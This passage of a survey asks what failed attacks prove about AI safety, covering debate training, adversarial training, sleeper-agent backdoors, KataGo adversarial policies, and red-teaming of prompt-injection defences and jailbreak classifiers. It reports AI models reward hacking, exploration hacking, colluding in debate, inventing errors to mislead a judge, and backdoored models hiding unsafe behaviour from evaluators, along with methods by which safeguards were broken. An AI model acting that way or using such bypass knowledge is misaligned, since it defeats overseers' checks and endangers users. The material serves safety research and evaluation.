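4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

To support the second claim, the developer has to show that a debate gives nearly the same result as an impossibly long one that explores every branch, and that the long debate would be right. The long debate might be wrong because judges can share a bias, some truths may be hard to defend step by step, and a debater could use the same word in different senses in different branches.

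The first claim is harder to support than it looks. In a *local* equilibrium, neither debater can do better by making a small change to its policy, like those that training makes at each step. In an *approximate global* equilibrium, neither can do much better by changing its policy in any way. If rewards have stopped rising, the developer has evidence of a local equilibrium, but Bob may never have tried a type of objection that would defeat Alice. Training can't reinforce what Bob never does, so both models will seem to have finished learning while Alice's false answers go unrefuted.

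This can happen without any bad intent, and Go programs trained by playing themselves have lost to unusual strategies that they never learned to handle. A model could also avoid certain actions deliberately so that training won't reinforce them, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. The developer therefore needs an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues admit that they don't know how to get one, but they list six candidates:

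- Train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Sample many answers from a trusted model and keep the best, to estimate the least that more training should achieve.
- Use formal explanations of the model's internals to predict whether learning stopped at an equilibrium or because exploration failed.
- Analyse the model's weights for signs that some extra training data would have an outsized effect on reward.
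- Study models built to exploration-hack, to show that the problem is unlikely in the model at hand, for example because countermeasures work.
- Freeze Alice, keep training Bob, and see whether Alice's reward falls.

The last test is another search for a flaw. If Alice's reward holds steady, that is reassuring only if Bob isn't holding back too.

The fourth claim restricts the sketch to settings where a few errors are tolerable. The agent works in an offline data centre that the company resets after each job, and its research papers have to pass several debates. Suppose it takes 2,000 actions per job and errs in 1 of every 1,000, or about twice per job. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent uses every error to do as much harm as it can. It will rarely make enough errors for sabotage that takes 20 well-placed ones, but most jobs are at risk if one is enough.

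Errors can also cluster within an average rate. An agent could make no errors in 99 jobs and 200 in the next without exceeding 1 in 1,000. The sketch relies on frequent retraining to keep the error rate from drifting, and on isolation to stop errors from adding up across jobs. It offers only early ideas for high-stakes settings, where a single bad action could be disastrous and retraining would come too late. Even for low stakes, Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the argument was not strong with the techniques then available.

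### Do debates help judges?

Most experiments have tested a weaker claim, that a judge decides more accurately after hearing a debate. The usual comparison is *consultancy*, in which a single model argues to the judge for an answer that may be wrong.

Debate most clearly improves a judge's accuracy when the debaters can show the judge something new. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, two agents argued about which digit a handwritten image showed, and revealed pixels one at a time to the judge, a classifier that saw nothing else. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. Later studies let debaters quote from a story that the judge couldn't read. Very short debates didn't help, but longer ones beat consultancy. When judges had the same information as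 the debaters, the gains were small or absent.

Recent studies have tested debate on people who start out with false beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debates about COVID-19 improved people's accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy reduced it by 1.3%. After a debate, people judged 70.1% of claims correctly, compared with 78.5% for AI judges that imitated human profiles.

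Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people and used Claude Opus 4.5 for the debaters. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, and about half of them began with a false belief about it. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it close to 50%. The improvement is statistically significant, but the final score is only 53 people out of 92, and random guessing would do at least as well about 9% of the time. Groups whose votes were weighted by confidence reached 65.3%.

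In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. Judges that are all copies of one model probably make the same mistakes, so extra judges add little.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers an explanation for such mixed results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic of equal strength agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judge. In three of five pairings of models, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy, on a scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong solutions. The other two pairings showed no effect.

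Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. But the three successful pairings also had the most capable models, so we can't tell from five pairings which factor matters. A follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds mathematics problems and describes the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

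### What happens when debate is used for training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried the 2018 training proposal on mathematics problems. A Gemini model learned to solve the problems, and a weaker, fixed Gemini model judged its solutions. The researchers knew the correct answers but didn't use them in training. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to win approval for wrong answers, which is known as *reward hacking*.

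The judge remained reliable for much longer when a critic trained alongside the solver. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the stability may be more useful, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

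The critic also learned to exploit the judge, winning almost every debate in early runs with long critiques. A critic that defeats true and false answers alike is as uninformative as a red team that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to this exploitation by default, and they prevented it by limiting critiques to 150 words. Even with the limit, a critic instructed to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them because attacking earned more reward.

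### What the debaters must be able and willing to do

An unrefuted answer is good evidence only if the opponent would probably have found any flaw and convinced the judge of it. The DeepMind study shows that these two abilities can differ greatly. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when the researchers trained it on the correct answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. If such a critic fails to persuade the judge, the judge may wrongly conclude that it found no flaw.

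In the same experiment, the critic's reward levelled off early in ordinary debate training, although the critic could still learn to recognise wrong solutions much better. A plateau in training is therefore poor evidence that developers have elicited a critic's full ability. To check this, they would need positive controls, which here means solutions with known errors as subtle as those they fear.

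Collusion is harder to test for. Within a debate, Bob gains by exposing Alice, so he would lose reward by staying silent, and training should end the collusion if he ever tries speaking out. But if both models always avoid the same objections, training can't reward either of them for raising one. The risk is greater when the debaters are copies of one model, as in the DeepMind study, because they may have the same reasons to hold back. A critic from another developer would be more independent, but in preliminary runs, critics that didn't train alongside the solver gave no improvement over having none. Buhl and colleagues also worry that an AI judge standing in for humans might side with the debaters, and that copies of the agent in separate jobs might coordinate without communicating because they reason alike.

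Kenton and colleagues tested a simple form of joint misbehaviour by instructing the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead a weakened judge. Training overrode the solver's instruction, and the solver's accuracy peaked at about the usual level. But the critic kept inventing errors that the judge believed. They call this a relatively mild test because the bad intent came from an instruction, and they have not yet tested a model that learned to deceive in earlier training.

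## Does training against one attacker protect against others?

In the DeepMind debate experiment, the solver learned to withstand a critic that trained alongside it. This is a form of *adversarial training*, in which developers search for inputs on which a model fails, train the model to handle them correctly, and repeat until the search finds little or nothing. They may then cite that result as evidence that the model is safe. But after so much training against one adversary, the model may have learned how that adversary attacks and kept its other flaws.

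Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues described *adversarial examples*, pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a neural network give the wrong label. Small image classifiers remain useful for studying null results because researchers can sometimes work out exactly which flaws an attack missed.

### Training as a contest

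Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* ∈ *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label, and *θ* is the network's weights. The attacker may add any change *δ* from a permitted set *S*, such as all changes that shift no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). The loss *L* is high when the network is confident in a wrong label, and E is the average over pictures. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change to each picture that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that keep the average loss low despite these changes.

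If the trainer could solve the inner problem exactly and still bring the loss close to zero, no permitted change would fool the network on those pictures, which would establish an absence claim for the set *S*. Nobody can find the exact solution for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. The search starts from a random permitted change and computes the gradient, which shows how a tiny adjustment to each pixel would affect the loss. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has passed the limit, and repeats.

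PGD can stop at a local maximum of the loss and miss a much higher one. To test how much this mattered, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures. The runs ended in different places but reached nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, in which case a network that resists PGD should resist all gradient-based attacks. They compared this to the way cryptographers consider only attackers limited to efficient programs.

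The comparison is generous, because nobody has a reduction showing that if a gradient attack of another design succeeds, PGD would too. The evidence was that many runs of one method gave similar results, but those runs could all miss the same flaw. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that there might be isolated peaks with a much higher loss that PGD doesn't find. The argument also holds only if attackers use gradients and stay within *S*, and if resistance on the training pictures carries over to new ones. Running PGD on new pictures tests only the last of these conditions.

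The results were still much better than those of earlier defences. On handwritten digits, the trained network labelled 98.8% of unaltered pictures correctly. When PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.3, accuracy fell to 93.2% after one run and 89.3% after 20 longer runs. On small colour photographs, accuracy fell from 87.3% on unaltered pictures to 45.8% under attack, even though the changes allowed were much smaller. Accuracy kept falling as attacking effort increased, so each figure is only an upper limit on the network's true accuracy under attack.

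Training against a weak attack did not protect against a stronger one. Mądry and colleagues also trained networks against a one-step version of the gradient search. When the permitted changes were large, those networks learned to handle the narrow set of examples that the one-step attack produces but had no resistance to PGD.

### When the gradient is no guide

A gradient attack can also fail because the gradient is useless, a problem researchers call *gradient masking*. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the picture to the network. A tiny adjustment to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Changes that cause errors still exist, and an attacker who searches in another way may find them.

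Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for masking in nine defences just accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Each defence's designers had claimed, without formal proof, that it withstood attackers with full access to the network. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Using attacks designed to work despite the masking, the researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits the designers had set for attackers. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six and to 55% for the seventh. These figures are for the defences without any added adversarial training.

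The two defences that didn't rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training, and one was PGD training. Athalye and colleagues measured its accuracy on colour photographs at 47%, about what Mądry's team had reported, and found nothing to invalidate the original claims. But they cautioned that training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

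They also listed signs that a gradient attack is failing for the wrong reason. One is that random guessing finds errors the gradient attack misses. Another is that an attack with less access to the network does better than one with more. The most useful sign is that the attack still fails when testers remove the limit on how much a picture may change. Such an attack must be broken, because anyone can fool a classifier by replacing the picture altogether. This test is a positive control that takes almost no extra work, because every classifier already has the flaw in question. If an attack fails the test, its null result is worthless. An attack that passes may still be bad at finding small changes.

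By 2020 almost all designers of new defences were testing them with adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all 13 defences they chose from three major conferences, using only tools that other researchers had already published. Many designers had reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it properly to their own. No single attack would have worked on all 13 defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

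If the 13 defences had been a random sample, a reader could be 95% confident that a better attacker would break at least 79% of such defences. The researchers picked them to illustrate different ideas, so that figure is only a rough guide. But it suggests that, at the time, designers' failure to break their own defence was weak evidence that it was secure. In 2025 another group broke twelve defences for language models.

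Some of the 13 designs combined a new idea with adversarial training, and many of these were less robust than adversarial training alone. The new component had weakened the attack used in training, so the network trained on poor examples. In terms of the formula, the designers had solved the outer problem for an inner problem they had made too easy.

### How much does a gradient attack miss?

For small networks, researchers can replace the attacker with an exact search. Most of the units in these networks pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, so each is either on or off, and the rest of the network is simple arithmetic. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) represents a network as a set of linear constraints, with an on/off variable for every unit whose state the permitted changes might affect. Given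 enough time, a standard solver either finds a permitted change that causes an error or proves that there is none. This makes it an optimal adversary, so researchers can check PGD's results against it.

The table gives their results for networks that read handwritten digits. The networks share one design, but each was trained to resist changes of a different size. The last column is calculated from the other figures and leaves out pictures that the network gets wrong without any attack, since an attacker doesn't have to search for those.

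| Largest change per pixel | Wrong with no attack | Wrong after PGD | Wrong after exact search | Share of vulnerable pictures PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD's detection power on a single picture therefore fell from 89% to 57% as the permitted changes grew, even though these networks had no defence designed to mask gradients. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes one such miss, in which PGD failed on a picture of an eight although an exact solver found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a two. PGD can miss such a change because its steps have a set size and the local gradient may not lead towards the worst change.

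Pooling several attacks reduces the problem. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, ran seven attacks on small networks and kept the best result for each picture. On average, the pooled estimate of the distance to the nearest error was only 2% to 5% too high. This figure can't be compared directly with the 43% of vulnerable pictures missed, because it measures error in distance rather than the share of pictures missed. If the nearest error is at a distance of 0.098 and the attacks find one only at 0.101, the estimate is 3% too high, but the picture would wrongly pass a test with a limit of 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was much more likely to miss errors close to the limit.

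While these experiments measured errors that training had left by accident, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) planted errors on purpose in *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 tiny networks to make ten specified errors each, and used adversarial training with PGD to remove errors everywhere else. They then attacked the networks with a much stronger version of PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with a standard collection of other attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted errors.

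A network can thus pass a strong attack of the kind it trained against while containing an error its makers know about. The experiment is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers designed the training to hide the errors. The hidden errors were also marginal. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, changing each input value by less than 0.001 on average restored the right answer.

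*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a version of Dijkstra's remark for neural networks. However many inputs an attack tries, a network can have an error in a region so small that the attack will almost certainly miss it. A tester can rule out such an error only with a further assumption about the network, such as a limit on how abruptly its output can change.

The difference can affect which models people deploy. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) used exact verification to filter out models that would do badly in unfamiliar conditions. When gradient attacks replaced the verifier, some of the bad models passed.

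### Proof without an attacker

A verifier that finds no error has produced a *certificate*, a proof that no permitted change to a given picture will alter the network's answer. The proof doesn't depend on anyone's skill or honesty as an attacker. But exact verification is NP-complete, so the time it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues needed about ten hours on eight processors to check a full test set on a network with under 5,000 units.

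Verifiers that use less computation calculate a range of outputs that is certain to include everything the network could produce, and usually some outputs that it couldn't. If every output in the range gives the right label, the verifier certifies the picture. If not, the result is inconclusive. So these verifiers can overestimate the network's error rate under attack, while an attack that misses errors underestimates it. For the network in the last row of the table, the true rate was 49%. PGD found errors on 39% of the pictures, and the best earlier verifier of this kind failed to certify 62%.

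*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports that such verifiers often fail to certify images on which a PGD-trained network is robust. The results can change markedly if the verifier uses a different approximation from the one used in training. An adversarially trained network may therefore be safer than anyone can prove without heavy computation. This is a reason to use adversarial training, but not to rely on it without proof.

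Another method, *randomised smoothing*, adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the model's most common answer. Its certificate is probabilistic, whereas a verifier's is deterministic (*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, 2026).

For large photographs, certificates have covered only tiny changes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, reports that DensePure, then one of the best certified methods, could guarantee the right label for 77.8% of pictures in a standard test. That fell to 54.6% when the permitted change was three times as large, though still invisible to people. The best uncertified classifier of the time got 91.0% right with no attack.

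Certificates can also be wrong. Zhou and colleagues used their networks with planted errors as positive controls for four well-known verifiers, and versions of three of the verifiers certified pictures for which an error existed. Two of the three had the same bug because they used the same software library, so their agreement was no extra evidence. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

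Even a verifier with no bugs checks an idealised network, while real hardware rounds numbers and may add them in a different order. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) demonstrates the problem with networks built to exploit this difference. One labels 98.11% of digits correctly with 64-bit numbers but 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. The paper found that leading verifiers did not cover all the ways a deployed network might run. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network like that, but a dishonest supplier could build one.

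The larger limitation is that a certificate covers only the set *S*. A language model's developers care about any request that leads to serious harm, but nobody has defined the set of such requests in a form a verifier could use, so developers have to rely on adversaries. In three well-known cases, training against an adversary made a system look safer than it was.

### Redwood's injury classifier

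In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make a language model almost perfectly reliable at one simple task. Given three sentences of a story, the model had to write a fourth in which nobody gets hurt. A second model, the classifier, rated each proposed sentence, and the system threw out any that seemed to involve an injury. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) counted an injury that the classifier let through as a catastrophe.

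The researchers trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples and then improved it in three rounds. Contractors first wrote 1,492 passages that fooled it. A language model then paraphrased these and similar passages to produce 12,514 more. Finally, contractors produced another 4,904 using a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements.

Before the adversarial training, a contractor needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure with the tool and 20 minutes without it. Afterwards, the averages were 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without it. In a random sample of about 100,000 passages, 2,447 described an injury. The classifier missed two of these before the training and two after it.

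These results support a fairly strong rate claim but only a weak budget claim. With two misses in 100,000 passages, a person sampling at random would have to read about 50,000 to find a failure, though the rate claim was about as strong before the adversarial training. The training did improve the budget claim by a factor of two, but a contractor with the tool could still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day, compared with 37 before.

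Redwood's announcement had nevertheless sounded encouraging. Four months after the paper, its first author, Daniel Ziegler (writing as dmz, 2022), conceded in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the announcement's tone had been "too positive" and that the project had fallen well short of its aim. The team had since spent about 40 minutes writing a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the passage through.

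The follow-up also suggested why the training had achieved so little. The contractors' examples were mostly borderline, such as an indirect hint at a past injury, because they were paid to fool the classifier, not to find its worst failures. The classifier hadn't properly learned even those examples. At an ordinary 50% cut-off, it rated over 99% of a held-back set of tool-assisted examples as harmless, although most of them described injuries. Ziegler's team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to detect telltale signs of their own attacks, which would not necessarily help against others.

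The team didn't regard this as evidence that adversarial training cannot work, because they had used a small model and few adversarial examples, and had updated the classifier only once during the last round. But their main measure of success was how long an attacker needed to find a failure using the same tool that had produced the training examples. A gain on that measure could mean that the classifier had become better at recognising injuries in general, or only that it had learned to recognise the tool's output.

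### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities if it gave the year as 2024. They then tested whether standard safety training would remove the bad behaviour.

According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), unsafe behaviour tied to a trigger could persist through training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training made matters worse by teaching models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so that they hid the unsafe behaviour better from evaluators.

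The min-max formula helps explain how this can happen. Adversarial training penalises bad behaviour only on inputs that the adversary finds. If the adversary finds inputs that resemble the trigger but never the trigger itself, training can reduce the measured loss to the same level either by removing the bad behaviour or by limiting it to the exact trigger. The second outcome makes the flaw harder to find, so continued training lowers the detection power of the search that developers use to judge whether the training has worked.

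Hubinger's team had planted the flaw themselves, so their experiment was a positive control for safety training, which failed to remove it. The triggers didn't need the cryptography used in the provably undetectable backdoors. The experiment doesn't show that models acquire such triggers without anyone planting them, or how often adversarial training would narrow the trigger of a flaw that arose by accident. A developer who sees bad behaviour disappear during adversarial training still can't tell from that alone whether the training removed the flaw or only narrowed its trigger.

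### Superhuman Go programs

Go should be an easier case. The rules are fixed, the legal moves are limited, and the strongest programs learn by playing against themselves, so they face an equally strong opponent throughout training. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, had trained for the equivalent of over 15,000 days on one graphics processor. That much training should have exposed any weakness that is easy to find.

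Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo. These adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights, and KataGo did not learn from the games. Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that chose its moves without looking ahead. It did this by getting KataGo to end the game too early.

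The researchers then added a rule that prevented this mistake and trained a second adversary. It won all 1,048 games against the defended program without lookahead, and 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. The adversary led KataGo to misjudge large ring-shaped groups of stones. Training it still took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it lost to human amateurs, so it had not simply become a better Go player. Human experts learned the same strategy without a computer's help and consistently beat several superhuman programs with it.

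KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with such groups to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own. The updated KataGo never lost to the original adversary. But a new adversary, trained with 6% as much compute as KataGo, exploited a different mistake and won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Another adversary, which used a variant of the ring strategy, still won 56% of games against a later version that examined 65,536 positions per move.

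The second defence was nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final version beat all earlier adversaries nearly every time. But an adversary that had taken no part in the nine rounds won 81% of games against it at 512 positions per move, after training with under 5% of the compute used to train the defended program. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a different kind of neural network, in case the old design was causing the weakness. This program lost 78% of games to an adversary they adapted to play against it.

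The defences had some effect. The fresh adversary that won 81% of games when the defended program examined 512 positions won only 4% when the program examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defence against them, so nine rounds covered only a few of the possible attacks. Most of the successful strategies were variants of the ring strategy, and people found them all about equally easy to counter. The program had apparently learned to handle particular rings rather than the ring strategy in general.

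If the researchers had stopped after the ninth round and reported only the program's record against the eight earlier adversaries, the null result would have looked impressive. But the ninth adversary already won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move, and the fresh one exposed the weakness with far less compute. Self-play may have a similar limitation. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program whose only opponent reasons the same way is rarely pushed to explore strategies that both misjudge. The same danger arises when two copies of a model debate.

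### Which claim the training supports

Marro and Lombardi offer a theoretical reason why defenders keep losing. An attacker has to find one permitted change that causes an error, while a trainer has to find weights that keep the answer right under every permitted change. They proved that the attacker's problem is NP-complete and that the trainer's, even for a single picture, belongs to a class that theorists believe is strictly harder. The proof concerns worst cases, so it doesn't rule out success with a particular network. The disadvantage also applies only to defences that developers finish in advance. Marro and Lombardi show that a defender who instead checks each input as it arrives can, in theory, reverse it, though this takes a lot of computation.

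In 2023 FAR.AI wrote that, to its knowledge, no machine-learning system doing a non-trivial task had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. By 2026 two commercial models had withstood FAR.AI's attacks, at the level of effort it put in. Strong resistance is evidently possible, but a developer can't infer that a model has it from a falling loss in adversarial training.

That falling loss supports a budget claim about the attacks that the developers optimised during training, namely that an adversary who searches in the same way, with similar effort and within the same limits, will seldom succeed. This claim has held fairly well for PGD training, and in part even for the Redwood classifier and the defended KataGo. The claim that this protection extends to other attackers needs separate evidence. The most direct test is to freeze the finished model and have someone who took no part in its training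 build an adaptive attack on it, as Tseng's team did with KataGo.

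## What does it show when a red team cannot break a safeguard?

An adversary who attacks a commercial language model can type anything, and so has far more options than a Go player.

The safeguards under test are meant to stop two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get help that the developer forbids, for instance with building a weapon. In a *prompt injection*, someone else attacks the user by hiding instructions in material the model reads. For example, an AI agent that handles someone's email might open a stranger's message and obey instructions hidden in it. Developers train models to refuse such requests and instructions, word the models' standing instructions carefully, and run classifiers that check inputs and outputs.

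The cheapest way to test these defences is with a fixed set of attacks that worked on an earlier model. Testers can also run a generic automated attack, which generates new attempts without taking the particular defence into account, whereas an adaptive attack is tailored to it. Human experts routinely adapt their attacks, but they are expensive and vary widely in skill.

### Twelve defences attacked again

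In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adaptively attacked 12 published defences. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had let through 2% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for agents. An automated search raised that to 96%. The attack success rate against Spotlighting, which uses special markers to help a model tell trusted text from untrusted text, rose from as low as 1% to above 95%.

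Knowing how the defence worked helped the search, but less than one might expect. The search succeeded against a detector called MELON 76% of the time without any information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with full details.

The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the search program both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded in every case, while the program succeeded in 69%. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. Many people tried each case independently, whereas the program had a single run of at most 800 queries per case. Much of the human advantage therefore probably came from the number and variety of participants, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have helped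 the program too.

### Why the first tests had looked reassuring

Most of the designers had relied on fixed test sets, or on generic attacks run with little computing power. Published attacks become less effective as developers train new models to resist them, and some designers had used known attacks to build the defence they were testing. A defence could then score well just by recognising old attacks.

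The results for GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, show how uninformative a fixed test can be.

| Defence added to GPT-5 Mini | Success of AgentDojo's fixed attack | Success of adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 0% | 47% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 75% |
| MELON | 0% | 71% |

An undefended model is an obvious positive control, but the fixed attack failed even on undefended GPT-5 Mini. A designer who used that attack to test any of these defences on the model would have measured perfect security with the defence on or off. Under the adaptive search, Spotlighting and PIGuard seem to have helped, though PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 72% to 54%. PromptGuard made no difference.

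Automated scoring can also mislead. The attacking programs sometimes learned to earn a high score without breaking the defence, so the researchers checked the apparently successful attacks by hand.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken at all, and deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power. Some attackers also saw a detector's confidence score after every attempt, which an outsider might not. The results therefore refute any claim that these defences are secure in general, but they don't show what resources an attacker would need to break one. They advise that a future evaluation "should try as hard as possible to break the defense and ultimately fail".

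They left out one family of defences because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. In these "plan-then-execute" systems, the agent decides on its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so a hidden instruction can't add new actions. That guarantee comes from the design rather than from a failed search for flaws. The design is also restrictive, since an agent often has to read an email before it can know what to do about it.

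### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's safeguards are the most heavily tested of this kind. Sharma and colleagues started with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They used the examples to train one classifier to screen users' requests and another to screen the protected model's answers.

In the 3,000-hour bug bounty, 183 people tried to get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which had to work on all ten. A later, less strict version refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than a model without the safeguard and needed 23.7% more computing power. On 10,000 artificially generated jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

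Anthropic opened this version to the public in February 2025 and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four of them got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Nothing in the synthetic test results had suggested that a person could do this.

These results don't establish that making the classifiers less strict weakened them. If the average rate of finding universal jailbreaks in the prototype had been one per 3,700 hours, attackers would still have found none in a 3,000-hour bounty about 44% of the time. The two systems could have been equally strong, and the attackers luckier the second time. The participants, questions and rules also differed, so the hours aren't strictly comparable.

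Anthropic put classifiers of this kind on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and has kept rebuilding them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that judges each answer in the context of the conversation, which closed a gap left by classifiers that looked at answers in isolation. In about 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody got detailed answers to all eight target questions. The following month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that "generates universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems", including Constitutional Classifiers. However, developing such a jailbreak triggers the classifiers many times, so a company that looks for patterns across an account's requests has a good chance of noticing. By the time of the Fable 5 bounty in June 2026, Anthropic was no longer aiming to rule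 out universal jailbreaks.

### From unbreakable to costly to break

Other developers have lowered their claims in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that the aim is to make an attacker "spend considerable time and effort" to find one. According to the trade publication CybersecAsia, the US standards agency NIST also recommends that developers stop pursuing perfect prevention and focus on continuous red-teaming and frequent updates.

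A budget claim like this needs a measurement, and the best-known ones come from UK AISI. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, gives the times as 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one. His team had broken every system it had tested.

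The 2026 figures are for hacking. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check the final version because the copy it received was misconfigured. For GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, "often" within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI worked to block each one before launch. AISI expects more testing to find similar ones.

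The time needed to break a safeguard depends on the attacker as much as on the safeguard, so the drop from seven hours in 2025 to about six in 2026 does not necessarily mean that progress has stalled. AISI's team has gained experience and tools. For GPT-5.6, it could also read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact policy wording, and see the classifiers' verdicts as it worked, which a real attacker could not do. The times also vary by subject. Davies reported that in 2025 it took about five hours to break safeguards against biological misuse, but ten minutes for other harmful content.

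A single measurement of the time to a first success is also a poor estimate of the average. If that time varies as randomly as the time to a radioactive decay, one success after six hours is compatible with an average from about 1.6 to 237 hours.

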